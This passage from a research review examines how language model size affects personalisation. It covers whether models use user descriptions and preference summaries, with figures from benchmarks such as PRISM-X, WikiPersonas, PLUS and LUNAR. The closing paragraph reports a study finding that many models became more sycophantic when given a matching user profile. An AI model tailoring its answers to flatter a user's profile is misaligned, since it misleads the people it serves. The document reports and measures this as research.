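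Answer length is an obvious possible explanation. Kirk and colleagues give an average first answer of 262 characters for the four prompted versions together, without a breakdown by size, but their estimates allow a rough check. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57, so length alone would produce an odds ratio of 0.70 if the 70B model's answers were 79 characters shorter than the 8B model's. Given the overall average of 262, the 8B model's answers would average about 301 characters (roughly 50 words) and the 70B model's about 222 (roughly 37 words).

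The 301 is close to the generic model's 306, as expected from the same 8B model under the same word limit. Perhaps the 70B model treated "around 50 words" as a ceiling. This is calculated, not measured, but Kirk and colleagues released the conversations, so anyone can check it.

Length explains the ratings less well. Cutting 79 characters from each of about three answers would shorten the conversation by about 240 characters. At 0.64 rating points per 100 characters, that accounts for only 1.5 of the six points. The 0.64 estimate comes from comparing equally specific conversations, but short answers tend to be less specific, so the true share may be larger. Speed is another possible cause. Larger models usually take longer to reply, and users would notice a delay next to three faster models.

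The user information itself could also have done more harm at 70B, if larger models react more strongly to a description. *Persona Lenses* (2026) found this pattern in models that process images as well as text. It scored how differently a model treats a web page when its prompt describes people with different interests. For sports, the score rose from 0.076 in a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.296 in a 32-billion-parameter one. For finance, it rose from 0.019 to 0.308. About 70% of the larger model's effect disappeared on copies of the pages without topic names, so the model may mostly have matched words in the description to words on the page.

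A stronger reaction to the description helps only if the description is informative. A model that relies heavily on "retired, never married" will give worse answers to the many questions where neither fact matters. However, participants thought the 70B answers were less personalised, which is some evidence that the model did not rely heavily on the profile. The evidence is weak, because participants mostly seemed to call an answer personalised when they liked it.

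### Other comparisons of small and large models

Lutz and colleagues also found that smaller models such as OLMo-2-7B outperformed larger ones such as Llama-3.3-70B. They had five open models simulate people from 15 demographic groups, each defined by a combination of attributes, in free-text and multiple-choice tasks.

OLMo and Llama come from different developers and differ in training data and instruction tuning, so size is only one possible reason for the difference in their results. Instruction tuning is another plausible reason, since Occhipinti and colleagues found that demographic descriptions improved the match with every group's ratings in base models but not in instruction-tuned ones. PRISM-X avoids this problem because both of its prompted models are Llamas. Its task was also different, and a model that imitates a group badly can still write answers that the group's members like.

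Very small models have a different weakness in that they may be unable to act on a description at all. *Profile-LLM* (2025) optimised prompts on Llama 3.1 8B to make it express a given personality, then gave the same prompts to other models. Within a model series, the prompts had less effect on smaller models, and they lowered the score of the one-billion-parameter Gemma. Optimising the prompt separately for each model removed this decline. Expressing a personality and writing for someone who has it both require a model to turn a description into behaviour, though they are different tasks.

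These results suggest that a model has to be large enough to use a description. Beyond that point, the effect depends on how the model was trained and whether the description contains anything useful, so it doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. Ryan and colleagues' experiment on PRISM is consistent with this. Including past choices in the prompt helped a 70B Llama predict people's preferences, whereas a 3B Llama did best with the demographic description.

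### The size of the summariser

Preference summaries involve one model that writes the summary and another that answers, and the sizes of the two can have different effects. PRISM-X varied only the answering model. GPT-4o wrote the summaries for both sizes, so the 70B model's low ratings can't be due to worse summaries.

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) compared a small summariser with a large one. They chose 50 famous people who disagree about subjects such as diet and politics, and had GPT-4 pick the answers each person would prefer. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's picks 78% of the time. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and GPT-4 then each wrote profiles from a few of these preferred answers, without being told whose they were. GPT-4 also wrote a reference profile of each person after being given the name.

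Zephyr's profiles had a word overlap of 0.23 with the right person's reference profile and 0.22 with a randomly chosen person's, so they contained almost nothing specific to the individual. GPT-4's figures were 0.29 and 0.26. These are higher partly because GPT-4 wrote the references in its own style, but that affects both figures, so the difference between them is a fairer measure. The difference was 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.01 for Zephyr. The larger model did better, but it too wrote mostly things that would fit anyone in the set.

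Training a small summariser can help more than replacing it with a large one. Nam and colleagues varied the summariser and the reward model separately in PLUS, their method for training the two together. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted the choices of artificial users. GPT-4o's size is blank because OpenAI has not published it.

| Summariser | Summariser size | Reward model size | Two kinds of user | Four qualities |
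|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 3B | 0.5B | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Untrained Qwen | 3B | 3B | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Untrained GPT-4o | – | 3B | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| Trained Qwen | 3B | 0.5B | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Trained Qwen | 3B | 3B | 69.9% | 62.5% |

Replacing the untrained 3B summariser with GPT-4o made no real difference on the first dataset and added two points on the second. A reward model six times as large added at most 2.4 points. Training the 3B summariser added about ten points on the first dataset and four to five on the second.

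The reward model also had to be trained to use the summaries. When Nam and colleagues trained only the summariser, accuracy was between 42% and 54%, which is no better than guessing.

These users are artificial and have simple preferences, so the table doesn't show that a 3B summariser is good enough for real people. Using ratings from real people, Sorensen and colleagues got more useful profiles from Gemini 1.5 Pro than from smaller untrained summarisers. A company without the data to train a summariser probably does best with a large one. This costs less than using a large answering model, because the summariser runs only when there is new feedback.

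### The size of the answering model

A good summary doesn't help if the answering model can't use it. Tang and colleagues put GPT-4's profiles of 50 famous people into Zephyr's prompt and had GPT-4 judge the answers as each person would. Zephyr with the profile won only 45% of comparisons against Zephyr without it. With two questions per person, the margin of error is about ten points, so the profiles may have done no harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't always effective for personalising small models.

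They then fine-tuned an earlier version of Zephyr on preference data with the profiles in the prompt, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The fine-tuned model with a profile won 68% of comparisons against the same model without one, and 64% against the original Zephyr. Without a profile, it won only 47% against the original. A seven-billion-parameter model can therefore use a new person's profile if it has been trained to do so.

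GPT-4 wrote the profiles, chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the improvement might be smaller with real people. Still, the untrained model didn't improve with the same profiles and the same judge.

Stronger models can use profiles without such training, as DeepSeek-R1 did with Chen and colleagues' untrained summaries. A small model can also write summaries that help a much larger one. In Nam and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, summaries from a 3B model improved GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices by 19.5%, but GPT-4.1's by only 2.9%. Perhaps GPT-4.1 was already better at predicting them, which left less for the summaries to add.

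### Frontier models

Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with frontier models. PRISM-X's size comparison doesn't support this, but it covers only 8B and 70B models from an older open family, so it is weak evidence about current commercial models. Studies of more capable models give the expectation some support, provided the prompt clearly states what the user wants.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) turned each user's strongest tastes in style into at most four short instructions, such as to be concise or use tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, followed these instructions for 100 user profiles and 100 prompts. Its personalised answers won 68% of comparisons with its ordinary answers when judged by the individual user's tastes, but 49% when judged by the average user's tastes. The gain therefore came from fitting the individual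 rather than from a general improvement in the answers.

The study compared this with choosing the best of ten models for each request:

| Method | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| Choose a model for each prompt, ignoring the user | 52% |
| Choose a model for each user and prompt | 65% |
| Give Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes as instructions | 68% |
| Choose a model from the user's tastes, then give it the instructions | 72% |

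Giving one model four lines of instructions did slightly better than choosing among ten models. However, these win rates are predictions from a model of each user's tastes, and the instructions state those same tastes. The 68% win rate shows that Gemini can follow accurate instructions about style, but not that a summariser could have inferred those instructions from a few dozen ratings, or that the users themselves would have agreed with the predictions.

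Models do worse on tests that require them to infer preferences. *LUNAR* (August 2026) is a benchmark in which models personalise answers using logs of what users have done. The best scores were far below the maximum of 5. Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model from Moonshot, averaged 2.97 with one type of memory, and Gemini Flash averaged 2.90.

*LUNAR* also compares detailed records, retrieved as needed, with compressed memory, which resembles a preference summary. Retrieved records gave better answers, but only by 0.18 points for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.23 for Gemini Flash, smaller gains than for smaller models. Replacing the original records with a summary apparently harms a capable model's answers less. But *LUNAR* reports that some larger models did no better than smaller ones, and concludes that parameter count doesn't determine how well a model personalises. It explains that personalising also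 requires filtering information and following instructions, which larger models don't always do better.

How users reveal a preference also makes a large difference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), which introduced the PrefEval benchmark, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow preferences that users had stated outright, then tested it on preferences they had only implied. On one topic, the fine-tuned model followed 55% of the preferences revealed through conversation in character, but only 14% of those revealed by choosing among options. PRISM's ratings are closer to choices among options, and a summariser's job is to turn them into the kind of preferences revealed in conversation or, better, into plain statements.

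Newer benchmarks focus on this harder problem. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has over 1,000 user personas across more than 300 kinds of task, and their preferences are mostly implicit and change over time. Unlike following four lines about style, doing well on this benchmark requires a model to detect a preference during some other task and to detect when that preference no longer applies.

Human judges have so far given lower ratings than automatic ones. Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly above neutral.

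More capable models don't reliably avoid the side effects of a profile either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more sycophantic with a matching profile. The effect was smallest in Claude Opus 4.6, but high stakes had mixed results among both stronger and weaker models. The effect grew for GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small GPT-4o Mini, and shrank for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older Llama 3.1 70B.
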